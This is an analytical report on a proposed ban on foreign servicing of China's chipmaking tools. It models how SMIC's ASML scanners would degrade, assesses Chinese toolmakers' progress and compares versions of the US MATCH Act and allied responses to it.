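N is the size of the fleet at the start, S is the stock of modules, f is the number of irreplaceable modules each scanner needs a year, and k is the number of kinds of module. T is the number of years the stock lasts, and the second formula applies once it has run out. The table changes one assumption at a time.

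| Case | Running after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case (f = 0.2, S = 140, k = 4) | 350 | 333 | 301 |
| No stock | 333 | 301 | 273 |
| Twice the stock | 350 | 350 | 333 |
| All failures in one kind of module, so donors are useless | 350 | 287 | 192 |
| Each scanner needs 1 module a year | 301 | 183 | 111 |
| Each scanner needs 2 modules a year | 235 | 86 | 32 |

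The number of irreplaceable modules each scanner needs matters most, especially in the first year. Donor scanners with no usable parts have a smaller effect, and only after several years. The size of the stockpile makes little difference, although it gets most of the attention.

That number depends mostly on the laser. At a busy fab's pace of about 4 billion pulses a month, a scanner with a modern Gigaphoton laser uses about 1.4 discharge chambers and 0.4 line-narrowing modules a year. If China can't replace those modules, they add 1.8 to the starting figure of 0.2, which gives the last row of the table. The whole fleet would need about 630 laser modules a year, so a stock of 140 would run out in under three months. If China can replace them, the starting case is closer to the truth and there is little loss in the first year.

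CNAS's prediction therefore holds if a ban cuts off laser parts as well as ASML's engineers, and if RSLaser and the grey market can't make up the shortfall. Gigaphoton's position could matter as much as ASML's. ChinaTalk asks whether Cymer and Gigaphoton would keep delivering lasers for scanners that ASML could no longer service, and concludes that it would depend on how governments wrote and enforced the ban. The more extreme prediction, that all the machines would stop within a year, requires harsher assumptions, because 47 scanners keep running in the model even with two modules a year, no stock and no usable donors.

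The model underestimates how long laser modules can last. They wear out by the pulse, so a fab can extend their life by printing fewer wafers, and it can run them past their rated life if it accepts less steady light. The model also overestimates the usefulness of donor parts, which have already used up some of their life and may not fit a different scanner model. It also counts a scanner as running even if its overlay has drifted too far for 7 nm work.

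China doesn't need all 350 scanners for its advanced chips, however. Under the harsher assumptions used earlier to test AEI's forecast, one scanner can print about 12,400 finished 7 nm wafers a year, so SMIC would need 29 to 58 scanners for its estimated capacity of 30,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. Even in the last row of the table, China would have enough scanners after three years if the government could get the surviving ones and their parts to SMIC.

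SMIC could also reserve its most accurate scanners for the finest layers and print the rest with older or less accurate ones. In the same calculation, the finest layers account for 48 of the 116 exposures, so 12 to 24 highly accurate scanners might be enough for them.

Much of the harm from such a policy would fall on memory makers and ordinary fabs. YMTC and CXMT are large companies with their own backers and would probably not give up parts willingly. But Beijing has already told SMIC to license its processes to a rival, so it may be able to make other companies share their parts. A servicing ban could easily do more damage to China's production of 28 nm chips and memory than to the AI chip production it is meant to stop.

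### Whether a ban would help China copy the scanners

In November 2026 @lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography specialist, objected to a ban for a different reason, warning that the scanners would keep running without ASML. The argument is that ASML protects its technology by servicing the machines itself. If it had to leave, Chinese toolmakers could repair and take apart a fleet worth more than $25 billion.

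According to the essay, the fleet's data would be even more valuable than its parts. ASML improves its scanners by studying how they behave in customers' fabs, and a new toolmaker has no fleet to study. The essay names Shanghai Aishengna as the company that would benefit. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (Tom's Hardware) reports that an anonymous source identified the company to Reuters in 2026 as the state-owned maker of China's first immersion scanners. It was founded only in August 2023 and has about $1 billion in registered capital.

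PhoneArena's *CEO of chip company reveals how far behind China's chip making capabilities* made part of this argument earlier. It warned that if ASML left repairs to Chinese firms, they could learn sensitive information and use it to build imitations.

The essay argues that a Chinese fab has little reason to put up with an unproven local machine as long as it can buy and maintain some ASML scanners, so local toolmakers never get the practice they need. Even Nikon can't get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs, though they are as good as ASML's, according to @lithos_graphein. The author would therefore keep some of the trade going and let the chips China makes as a result become obsolete.

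YMTC's experience supports the point about incentives. Before October 2022 it had little reason to help a Chinese company copy a Lam part, but within a year it was doing so urgently. Chinese toolmakers then took over major steps in its production. YMTC's loss of a foreign supplier gave them a demanding customer and real machines to work on.

If having the machines were enough to copy them, China would probably have done so by now. It has owned immersion scanners for years, and nothing physically prevents a fab from opening one. According to Asia Times, Brandon Weichert, an editor at The National Interest, claimed that Chinese technicians had opened one, broken it and called ASML for help, but nobody has confirmed the story, so it is weak evidence. The essay itself says that China's attempts have been failing for nearly two decades and that lithography has "no shortcuts". *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet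 Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about EUV scanners. An engineer can learn the shape of a lens by measuring it, but not how Zeiss polishes it to that shape.

The claim about data is harder to judge. If even the fabs can't see the data, ASML's departure wouldn't by itself let anyone else read it. A toolmaker would first have to get around ASML's software, perhaps with help from former ASML engineers. The data would then be more useful for keeping old scanners accurate than for building the first new one, although both would help China.

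Supporters of a ban also think that servicing helps China's toolmakers. CNAS reasons that it leaves China's few lithography engineers free to develop new machines, and Chiu likewise argues that it speeds up the development of China's own scanners. This is plausible in the short run. Over a longer period, a ban could instead help the toolmakers, because engineers who spent three years keeping ASML's machines running would learn a great deal about how to build one.

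A ban would probably help Aishengna somewhat, mainly by making fabs more willing to share information and test its machines. The essay calls the likely result an "irreversible catastrophe", a much stronger claim than its evidence supports. The disagreement is also partly about timing. The author thinks Washington has time to wait, but someone who expects the next few years of AI chip production to matter most could accept the essay's whole account of how China would learn and still want the servicing to end.

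## Whether Chinese machines can replace foreign ones

A servicing ban would hurt SMIC only as long as it needs the machines that ASML and Tokyo Electron maintain. Chinese toolmakers already sell workable substitutes for many etchers and deposition machines but have almost none for scanners.

News reports about Chinese machines often confuse three stages of development. A prototype works in its maker's laboratory. In a trial, a fab runs test wafers to check whether the machine is fit for production. In volume production, the machine processes wafers for sale every day. Fabs typically take 3 to 24 months to validate a new machine, according to 张甜甜's *半导体设备企业三季报* (2026), so a machine delivered today may not make a saleable chip until 2028.

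### Market shares

Estimates of Chinese companies' share of chipmaking equipment sales in China vary widely. *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), a research note from the brokerage Bernstein, puts it at 21% in 2025, up from 16% in 2024. The market research firm Yole puts it at 23.2%, according to Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026). Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) gives a breakdown by machine. China's semiconductor industry association claims 35%, according to TrendForce.

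| Chinese makers' share of sales in China, 2025 | Bernstein | Yole | Industry association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | 31% | Over 30% | Over 40% |
| Deposition | 27% | Over 30% | Over 40% |
| Coating and developing | Among the two lowest | About 12% | No figure found |
| Inspection and measurement | 10% | About 12% | 25% |
| Lithography | Among the two lowest | Under 5% | 18% |
| All equipment | 21% | 23% | 35% |

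The association's 18% for lithography consists mostly of machines for older chips and for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The two lower estimates are probably a better guide to what SMIC can use. Even these give an incomplete picture, because they count an etcher in a 28 nm fab the same as one in a 7 nm fab.

### Etching and deposition

Bernstein estimates that AMEC and Naura make 95% of the Chinese-made dry etchers sold in China. Naura also accounts for about two-thirds of Chinese toolmakers' sales of deposition machines. It was the world's fifth-largest chip toolmaker by sales in 2025, up from eighth in 2022, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026).

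The evidence is less clear on how fine a chip these etchers can make. In June 2026 TrendForce, citing the Japanese news site Newswitch, reported that Naura's 28 nm etching equipment had entered volume production and that AMEC had started a trial of 14 nm machines at SMIC. AMEC claims much more in its own half-year report, which describes several key etching steps for "advanced" logic and memory chips as already in large-scale production, according to 钛媒体's *中微公司：上半年净利润同比增长300%* (2026).

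Both accounts could be true. A chip needs dozens of etching steps and some are fairly easy, so a fab can use Chinese machines for the easy ones and Lam or Tokyo Electron machines for the rest. AMEC claims to have sold SMIC at least 800 machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs*. Some of them probably work on SMIC's 7 nm lines, but there is no public proof that they do the hardest steps there.

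In deposition, Naura's furnaces make up more than 60% of the equipment on SMIC's 28 nm lines, according to TrendForce's January report, which presumably means more than 60% of the furnaces. AMEC says it has delivered tungsten deposition machines in batches to a leading logic chipmaker and that several others have validated its machines for making transistor gates. AMEC's claims appear in 中华网's *全球出货突破500个反应台，中微公司先进薄膜设备成为新增长点* (2026), which reads like a press release and names neither the customers nor the node.

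The weak spot for Chinese toolmakers is atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. Fabs commonly use it to make the spacers in multi-patterning. Chinese companies had less than 1% of world sales of these machines in 2024, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. AMEC's new machines of this type deposit metals for gates and wiring, not the films used for spacers.

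Chinese toolmakers' biggest problem in 2026 has been filling orders. Naura's third-quarter revenue grew by only 1.3%, while world equipment sales grew by 45%, according to SEMI (2026). Naura said a shortage of certain supplies had strained its deliveries, and its profit margin fell partly because it gave large customers discounts, according to 财经网's *订单规模扩大 半导体设备商业绩频报喜* (2026). Some of the slowdown may be due to timing, since toolmakers usually book a sale only after the customer accepts the machine. AMEC's order book for etching and deposition machines was full into the first half of 2027.

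### Coating, developing and inspection

Kingsemi is the best-known Chinese maker of coater/developers. Neither its market share nor the finest node its machines work at in production appears to be public. Chinese suppliers together have about 12% of this market by Yole's count, and Bernstein saw little progress in 2025.

Li reports in *China's ACM ships first KrF coater-developer to logic fab* that ACM Research, a newer entrant, shipped its first coater/developer for KrF lithography to a logic fab in September 2025. KrF scanners use 248 nm light and print coarser layers than the immersion scanners SMIC uses for its finest layers. For those layers, the resist has to withstand a moving film of water, and the coater has to keep up with the scanner. The coater/developer is probably the Tokyo Electron machine that SMIC would find hardest to replace.

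Inspection machines are also mostly foreign. Bernstein estimates that Chinese makers' sales rose 63% in 2025, but from a very low base, and Yole still describes high-end inspection as dependent on imports. Skyverse, one of the leading Chinese suppliers, lost 95 million yuan (about $13 million) in the first nine months of 2026, although its new products were passing their trials. There seems to be no public information on which nodes these machines are used for in production, either. A ban on Dutch and Japanese servicing would probably affect inspection less than other types of equipment, because the market leader, KLA, is American and already cannot service its machines at advanced Chinese fabs.

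### Immersion scanners

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is China's oldest scanner maker. Its most advanced machine in volume production is a dry scanner for 90 nm chips. SMEE announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips in 2023, but no fab has used it, according to Tom's Hardware. Even the older machines have a poor reputation. An executive at another Chinese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that one SMEE scanner still didn't work properly after a year in a customer's fab.

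Shanghai Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei, got further. SMIC began testing its immersion scanner in September 2025, hoping to use it on a production line from 2027. The Financial Times compared the design to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008.

Shanghai Aishengna, the state-owned company behind China's first immersion scanners, has since taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. On 29 July, a Reuters report in The Straits Times described this as mass production but added that the machines were expected to need further testing. The next day, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five and that fabs were validating them.

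By either account, these machines are at the trial stage. JP Morgan analysts agreed, noting that volume production depends on yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. Nobody has published throughput or overlay figures for Aishengna's scanner. ASML's best immersion scanner exposes 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm.

The news casts some doubt on a recent forecast. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) pointed out that only a month earlier, the AI Futures Project had predicted commercial-scale Chinese immersion scanners in the mid-2030s. Five trial machines do not refute that forecast, but 20 working ones by the end of 2027 would come close to refuting it.

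### EUV prototypes

China's EUV programme is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light. The prototype had not yet exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. The programme reportedly has more than 3,000 researchers and is coordinated by Huawei.

Two Chinese teams have published figures for EUV light sources, and both fall short of commercial machines. One team's source converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs roughly 5.5%. The other team's source has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 for ASML's production machines.

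The government wants chips from the prototype by 2028, while Reuters' sources thought 2030 more realistic. Either date would be quick. ASML shipped its first sample EUV machines in 2006, and TSMC and Samsung were not using the technology in production until 2019. China knows that the approach works and has former ASML engineers to help, but its prototype is still behind where ASML was in 2006.

### Why lithography lags

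A fab can start a new etcher on one easy step, but a new scanner has to align its patterns with those that other scanners printed underneath, and each model distorts the image in its own way. A fab that adds one Chinese scanner to a line of ASML machines may therefore get worse overlay on every layer that the two share.

The scanner depends on several technologies that few companies have mastered. The lens has to keep the image accurate to within a few nanometres across a field 26 mm wide. The laser has to stay steady for months. The wafer stage has to move fast while tracking its position to about a nanometre. In ASML's EUV machines, the stage checks and corrects its position 20,000 times a second.

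Money helps with each of these, but they also have to work together. Christophe Fouquet told Nikkei Asia that the people who work on ASML's light source mostly don't know how the optics work. Aishengna still imports many critical components from Japan, and late deliveries of them limited its 2026 output to about five scanners, according to Tom's Hardware.

Then there is the experience that comes from running many machines for many years. Suppose a scanner can fail in 200 different ways, and each kind of fault occurs on average once in ten years of running. Each scanner then breaks down about 20 times a year. Five scanners have about 100 breakdowns in their first year, and about 79 of these are of a kind that their maker has never seen before:

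200 × (1 − e^(−5 × 0.1)) ≈ 79

Nearly all 200 kinds of fault would have occurred in a fleet of 350 scanners within a few months. ASML therefore already knows how to fix most faults, while Aishengna's engineers would have to work out almost every repair from scratch. TrendForce's *ASML EUV Dominance & China's Semiconductor Equipment Push* (2025) similarly argues that the barrier in EUV lies more in ASML's suppliers and its three decades of production data than in the machine itself.

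### Whether controls speed up substitution

In October 2026, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters that passing the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology, as Zhang reports. He said he hoped American politicians would see after the November midterm elections that the bill was not a good idea, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026).

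The mechanism ASML describes is real, though ASML would lose sales under the bill. SMIC and CXMT have put up with significant yield losses from Chinese machines. A Naura engineer told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers share the data and settings from their foreign machines to help local toolmakers tune their own. The combined revenue of China's five largest toolmakers rose 473% between 2019 and 2024. CSET thinks the controls almost certainly contributed to the demand for Chinese machines.

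Gregory Allen's 2024 analysis for CSIS is the most careful reply. He points out that Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips an official goal in 2006, long before any of the present controls. A 2015 roadmap then set targets for equipment:

- Half of the equipment for 90–32 nm chips should be Chinese before 2020.
- Half of the 90 nm lithography machines should be Chinese before 2020.
- 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm chips should be Chinese before 2025.
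- China should make its own immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030.

The money came early too. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the October 2022 controls. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers had been growing very fast since 2015, and the rate of growth slowed somewhat after 2021. With all this support, Chinese toolmakers still supplied only 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023 and 3.2% of the world's. (Bernstein's estimate for China was higher, at 15%.)

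Allen accepts that export controls made Chinese companies more eager to buy local machines, but he argues that this demand doesn't mean Chinese toolmakers can build them. Since October 2022, the toolmakers have been unable to legally buy American components or hire American experts, which makes the machines harder to build.

YMTC had more than 800 people working on replacing American equipment in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it. Allen uses this to show that the effort to replace foreign machines came before the controls. But YMTC feared controls, because the United States had cut off the telecoms company ZTE the year before. So the threat of controls had already begun to influence Chinese buyers, much as ASML says.

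The 2015 targets are a rough check on both sides. China missed the date for immersion scanners by more than a year. Its share across all equipment was only 16% in 2024, so it almost certainly missed the 30% target for 20–14 nm as well. If controls had greatly sped up China's progress, it should have been ahead of its plan, though the targets may have been unrealistic.

Allen's market data stop in 2023, and the market has changed since. According to Yole, Chinese toolmakers' share rose from 8% of a $30.0 billion market in 2021 to 23.2% of a $46.7 billion market in 2025. Their sales therefore grew from about $2.4 billion to $10.8 billion. Foreign companies' sales also grew, from $27.6 billion to $35.9 billion, because Chinese fabs were buying more equipment overall.

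In 2025, as stockpiling eased, Tokyo Electron's sales in China fell by 20% and Applied Materials' by 12%, but Lam's rose by 36%. Lin and colleagues attribute Lam's rise to demand from advanced logic fabs, and say most of its etchers are not banned for such fabs. Lam still needs a licence to supply advanced fabs, so they must mean something narrower, perhaps that no countrywide ban covers these models. Chinese fabs evidently still choose American etchers when they can get them, despite years of encouragement not to.

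The controls have probably sped up substitution in etching and deposition, where Chinese companies had decent machines and mainly needed customers. Lithography has faced the strictest controls and made the least progress, and it shows little sign of the same effect. Allen argues that how hard a machine is to make matters more than the controls do. The comparison can't prove this, since governments deliberately put the strictest controls on the machines that are hardest to copy.

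### Whether foreign scanners keep Chinese ones out

If customers would turn to Aishengna after losing ASML, then being able to buy from ASML must be keeping them from Aishengna now. @lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography specialist, goes further and expects that continued sales of some immersion scanners would block Chinese rivals permanently.

ASML sold most of its immersion scanners to China in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and no Chinese immersion scanner was in volume production. SMIC's founder has joined AMEC's chief executive in urging Chinese fabs to test local machines on their production lines, which suggests that fabs aren't eager to do so. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) describes the lack of close feedback from fabs as the critical barrier at advanced nodes.

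But fabs would also have bought from ASML if no Chinese scanner was worth buying. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to check whether Aishengna is short of customers or unable to build enough scanners. It seems to have customers, with three large chipmakers waiting for scanners that it can't build fast enough because parts from Japan arrive late. CXMT is one of the three, although it has faced fewer restrictions on foreign equipment than SMIC.

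Since the end of 2025, Beijing has also required chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. This doesn't guarantee customers for the new scanners, although Tom's Hardware says it does. Lithography takes about a quarter of the world's spending on chipmaking equipment, so a Chinese fab with a similar budget could buy every scanner from ASML and still comply if two-thirds of its other equipment spending went to Chinese suppliers.

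Neither side yet has figures comparing fabs that can buy from ASML with fabs that cannot, but better evidence should arrive in 2027 and 2028. If fabs avoid Chinese scanners because they can get foreign ones, those that cannot buy from ASML should run many more saleable wafers on Aishengna's machines than those that can. If the Chinese scanners aren't good enough, both groups will keep them on test wafers and place few repeat orders.

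### How long a servicing ban would matter

The effect of a ban would wear off at very different speeds. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how long losing the foreign engineers would hurt SMIC's advanced fabs.

| Machine | Most advanced use with public support | Stage of the newest Chinese machine | How long a ban would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | 28 nm in production; AMEC claims more | Trial at 14 nm at SMIC | 1–3 years |
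| Deposition | 28 nm in production (furnaces); AMEC claims more | Production at logic fabs, by AMEC's account | 1–3 years, longer for atomic layer deposition |
| Coating and developing | No node public | First KrF machine shipped to a logic fab in 2025 | 3–5 years |
| Inspection | No node public | New products passing trials | Little change, since KLA has already left |
| Immersion scanners | None (90 nm for dry scanners) | Trial | Until 2030 at the earliest, perhaps the mid-2030s |
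| EUV scanners | None | Prototype | No effect, since SMIC has none |

The estimate for etching and deposition machines is based on order books. An AMEC etcher ordered in December 2026 would probably arrive in the second half of 2027 and then take 3 to 24 months to validate, so most replacements would come between late 2027 and 2029. YMTC moved major production steps to Chinese machines in about two years after its American suppliers left. The estimate for coater/developers is closer to a guess, because so little information is public.

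Scanners would take much longer to replace, even on generous assumptions. SMIC needs something like 29 to 58 ASML scanners for its advanced chips. If a Chinese scanner did half as much work, SMIC would need 58 to 116. If Aishengna made five in 2026 and 20 a year after that, sent them all to SMIC, and all of them could print 7 nm layers, it would deliver the 58th in 2029 and the 116th in 2032. Validation could add up to two years. Aishengna might well increase its output faster, but Hua Hong and CXMT also want scanners, and the machines may not be accurate enough for 7 nm at first.

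Other forecasts cover a similar range. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told the state-run Global Times that Chinese lithography would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Didier Scemama of BofA Global Research told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that progress could take five, ten or fifteen years, and that the result would probably not match ASML but would be "good enough for China".

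Japan could also lengthen the wait by restricting the components that Aishengna imports. A ban that stopped Tokyo Electron's engineers but did not restrict those components would disrupt the machines China can replace soonest, while Japanese suppliers kept helping China replace the scanners.

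## The MATCH Act and the allied response

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (MATCH Act) would restrict foreign repairs at SMIC and the foreign components that go into Chinese machines. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies a deadline to match American controls, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. As of 9 December 2026, the measure was part of the annual defence bill, and there was no report that either chamber of Congress had passed the negotiated text.

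### How the bill would work

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026. The bill's official record lists five more Republicans and five Democrats as sponsors, including John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee had called for equipment controls covering all of China.

The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), has four main steps:

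1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, US officials list the machines and fabs that need controls.
2. American diplomats ask allied governments to adopt matching controls, including on servicing. They start at once, without waiting for the list.
3. Within 150 days, officials either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country has done so or name the countries that have not. They can extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days.
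4. If they can't certify every country, they extend US controls to machines from the countries they named, prohibit exports from those countries to the listed fabs, and refuse licences for servicing there.

An allied supplier country is any country outside a list of adversaries that makes controlled machines or components for them. That probably includes Germany, where Zeiss makes ASML's lenses.

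The fourth step would take effect if even one country failed to align. The export bans would then apply only to countries that had not aligned, but the servicing rule would cover aligned countries too. A Dutch engineer could therefore need an American licence because Japan had refused to cooperate. Officials could later lift the rule for items from a country that had aligned, but they would not have to.

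The bill covers any foreign machine with any amount of controlled American content, and any machine containing a chip that American technology probably helped to make. BIS already presumes this about every chip, so the bill would in effect cancel the exemption that the Netherlands and Japan have had since December 2024.

The MATCH Act's countrywide controls would apply to certain "chokepoint" machines at almost any fab in China, while a separate entity-based ban would stop nearly everything from going to particular fabs. Existing foreign-owned fabs, such as Samsung's memory fab in Xi'an, would be exempt from the countrywide controls.

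The original bill and both later House drafts define servicing the same way. The definition covers work "in-person or remote", including installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, software updates, training, troubleshooting and the "transfer of industry best practices for maintenance". Cleaning a scanner's nozzle probably needs no Dutch licence today, but under this definition even phone advice on how to clean it would count as servicing.

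### Machines that China can make itself

The bill treats a machine as a chokepoint if no adversary country makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Once China makes a comparable machine in high volume, the machine no longer counts as a chokepoint, and there is little point in withholding it.

The original clause required officials to judge Chinese capabilities as of the day the bill became law, so later progress would not have counted. The next version removed that date and kept the annual review, so a type of machine could drop off the list in a later year.

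But some machines are on the list regardless of what China can make. In the original version, these included every immersion scanner, cryogenic etchers, machines for depositing cobalt, and machines that make the vertical connections used in high-bandwidth memory. ASML's immersion scanners would therefore stay controlled even if Aishengna's became just as good. The exit clause is more useful to Tokyo Electron, because China already makes some competent etchers and deposition machines, but it would not help the company sell to SMIC's listed fabs.

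### What changed between the versions

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. For that meeting, Baumgartner offered a milder replacement (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). In June he proposed adding a slightly narrower text to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

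| | Original | April substitute | June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Servicing at listed fabs | Licence required, and officials refuse it | Licence required | Licence required |
| Exports that allies must stop | All to listed fabs | Nearly all to listed fabs (presumption of denial) | Nearly all to listed fabs (presumption of denial) |
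| Machines always covered | All immersion scanners, cryogenic etchers and others, plus anything that already needs a licence | Machines in specified US control entries, plus anything for which governments already presume denial | Machines in specified US control entries |
| SMIC's fabs | Any that SMIC or its partners own or have ever owned | Advanced fabs, and others under US restrictions on 1 January 2026 | Same as April |

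The change to servicing matters most for SMIC. The original bill would have banned servicing at the listed fabs, while the later versions only require a licence. The later versions also require officials to certify that servicing applications "are reviewed under the same standard", which is ambiguous. Because this wording follows a clause about the presumption of denial for exports, it could mean that servicing faces the same presumption, or only that the United States and its allies must treat applications alike. The Commerce Department would have a good deal of freedom to choose between these readings.

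The blanket rule on cryogenic etchers was dropped in April. These machines, which Lam and Tokyo Electron both make, chill the wafer to etch very deep, narrow holes, mainly in flash memory. Dropping the rule helps YMTC more than SMIC. Officials could still control a cryogenic etcher if it matches one of the specified entries or they decide China makes nothing comparable.

The later versions also drop the words "all deep ultraviolet immersion photolithography machines", but this change has less effect. They refer instead to an entry in the US control list and remove one of its conditions. That condition appears to concern overlay, so even the least accurate immersion scanners would probably still be covered.

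Baumgartner also removed a list of 15 Chinese companies, and Huawei and Hua Hong are no longer specifically named among the fabs. SMIC gained less from the changes because the newer versions still single it out through an earlier defence law that names SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and because it is on the Entity List. Most of its older fabs would therefore probably count as restricted, and ASML would need a licence to repair a scanner that makes only 28 nm chips.

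All three versions of the MATCH Act also cover the factories of Chinese toolmakers. If the allies adopted the same controls, Japanese suppliers would have to stop selling Aishengna nearly all the components it imports. That could delay Chinese-made scanners more than any change to ASML's repair visits would.

The controls may not last long enough to make full use of that delay. Each version of the bill expires after five years, which would be the end of 2031 if the president signed it in December 2026. Chinese scanners may not be able to replace ASML's by then. The Commerce Department could probably keep similar rules under its existing powers, but the act would not require it to.

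### The defence bill

Congress rarely passes export control bills on their own, so the sponsors attached this one to the National Defense Authorization Act. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by mid-July lawmakers were moving to add three China-related export control measures to the act. The other two concern AI chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed from lawmakers on 3 December.

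The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* on 8 December. The text combines the version the committee approved on 16 June with the one the House passed on 22 July.

A US defense bill includes the MATCH Act, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. They quote Chris McGuire, who has long argued for tighter equipment controls, as saying that negotiators had softened the act. By his account, the act would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical machines that China can now buy.

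McGuire's comments concern exports, and Shepardson and Freifeld don't mention repairs, so neither source establishes whether the act still includes the servicing clause. A law that banned only sales would stop China from adding foreign scanners, but ASML and Tokyo Electron could go on maintaining the machines already there. Such a law would threaten SMIC's present output much less than one that also banned servicing.

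Hours before the text came out, there were reports that the measure might wait until 2027. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought it was too broad and might not make it into the defence bill without changes, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He was wrong about its inclusion, though he may have been right that it needed softening. It could still slip if Congress fails to finish the defence bill in December, which would be unusual, since it has passed one every year for more than half a century. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote as early as that week. The Senate would then have to pass the same text and the president sign it.

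If the president signed on 31 December and the final law kept the June deadlines, the allies would have until 28 August 2027, or 27 October with the extension. Chinese companies would have the same time to stockpile. At their 2024 pace of about 90 immersion scanners a year, they could buy 59 in the 240 days to 28 August, compared with 37 in the original 150 days. SMIC needs only about 29 to 58 scanners to make all its advanced chips. ASML might not be able to build that many extra machines so quickly, and the Dutch government could refuse to license them. But fabs could also use the time to buy laser modules and other spares, which are easier to store than scanners and would matter more in the first year of a servicing ban.

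### Who supports and opposes it

Baumgartner told reporters that the act would stop sales of the world's most advanced chipmaking equipment to China. The bill also gives commercial reasons, including "a level global playing field". This addresses the American toolmakers' complaint that SMIC can buy from ASML and Tokyo Electron instead.

American toolmakers have mixed interests in the bill. It would take restricted Chinese customers away from their foreign rivals but would not give the American companies those customers back. It would also add any newly listed American machines to the countrywide controls. Nearly all of the American companies' Chinese sales in fiscal 2024 went to customers that were unrestricted at the time, so these companies have a lot to lose if the lists grow. Two clauses in the later versions seem to address this worry. One prevents officials from using the waiver in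 a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones. The other specifies that nothing in the act directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies don't match.

ASML warns that the bill would speed up Chinese competition, and it would also cost the company a lot of money. The investment research firm Morningstar estimates that €5–7 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, while IO+, drawing on the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, gives a figure of up to $9 billion. ASML's revenue was running at about €37 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, which would be roughly €7.4 billion. On either estimate, ASML would therefore lose most of its Chinese business. That looks somewhat high for the softened versions of the bill, which would still let ASML sell many dry scanners to ordinary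 fabs.

Tokyo Electron depended on China for an even larger share of its revenue in fiscal 2024, and it has more Chinese competitors. ASML's Chinese customers would be unable to buy most scanners elsewhere, but many of Tokyo Electron's could switch to Naura or AMEC and might never come back.

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risks for ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Faisal reported in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026) that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Jetten argued that it would damage American interests as well as ASML. The trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December, just after the text of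 the negotiated bill came out. That was too late to keep the measure out of the text, but he could still press Congress to remove it or the administration to apply it leniently.

The European Commission has sided with the Netherlands. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies must agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another, according to IO+.

Japan has similar commercial interests but is more exposed. Canon and Nikon could lose sales along with Tokyo Electron, and China's earlier threats give the Japanese government good reason to avoid a public quarrel with either Washington or Beijing. Beijing has been much less restrained. In July it denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow.

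### Enforcement through American parts

The United States can't send inspectors into a Dutch warehouse without Dutch permission, so it would rely on ASML's need for American components, including Cymer's lasers and scanner modules from ASML's own factory in Wilton, Connecticut. The bill expressly allows officials to restrict how foreign companies use "essential components" that are already under US jurisdiction. The Commerce Department could, for example, let Cymer ship lasers to the Netherlands only if ASML promised not to put them in scanners for China.

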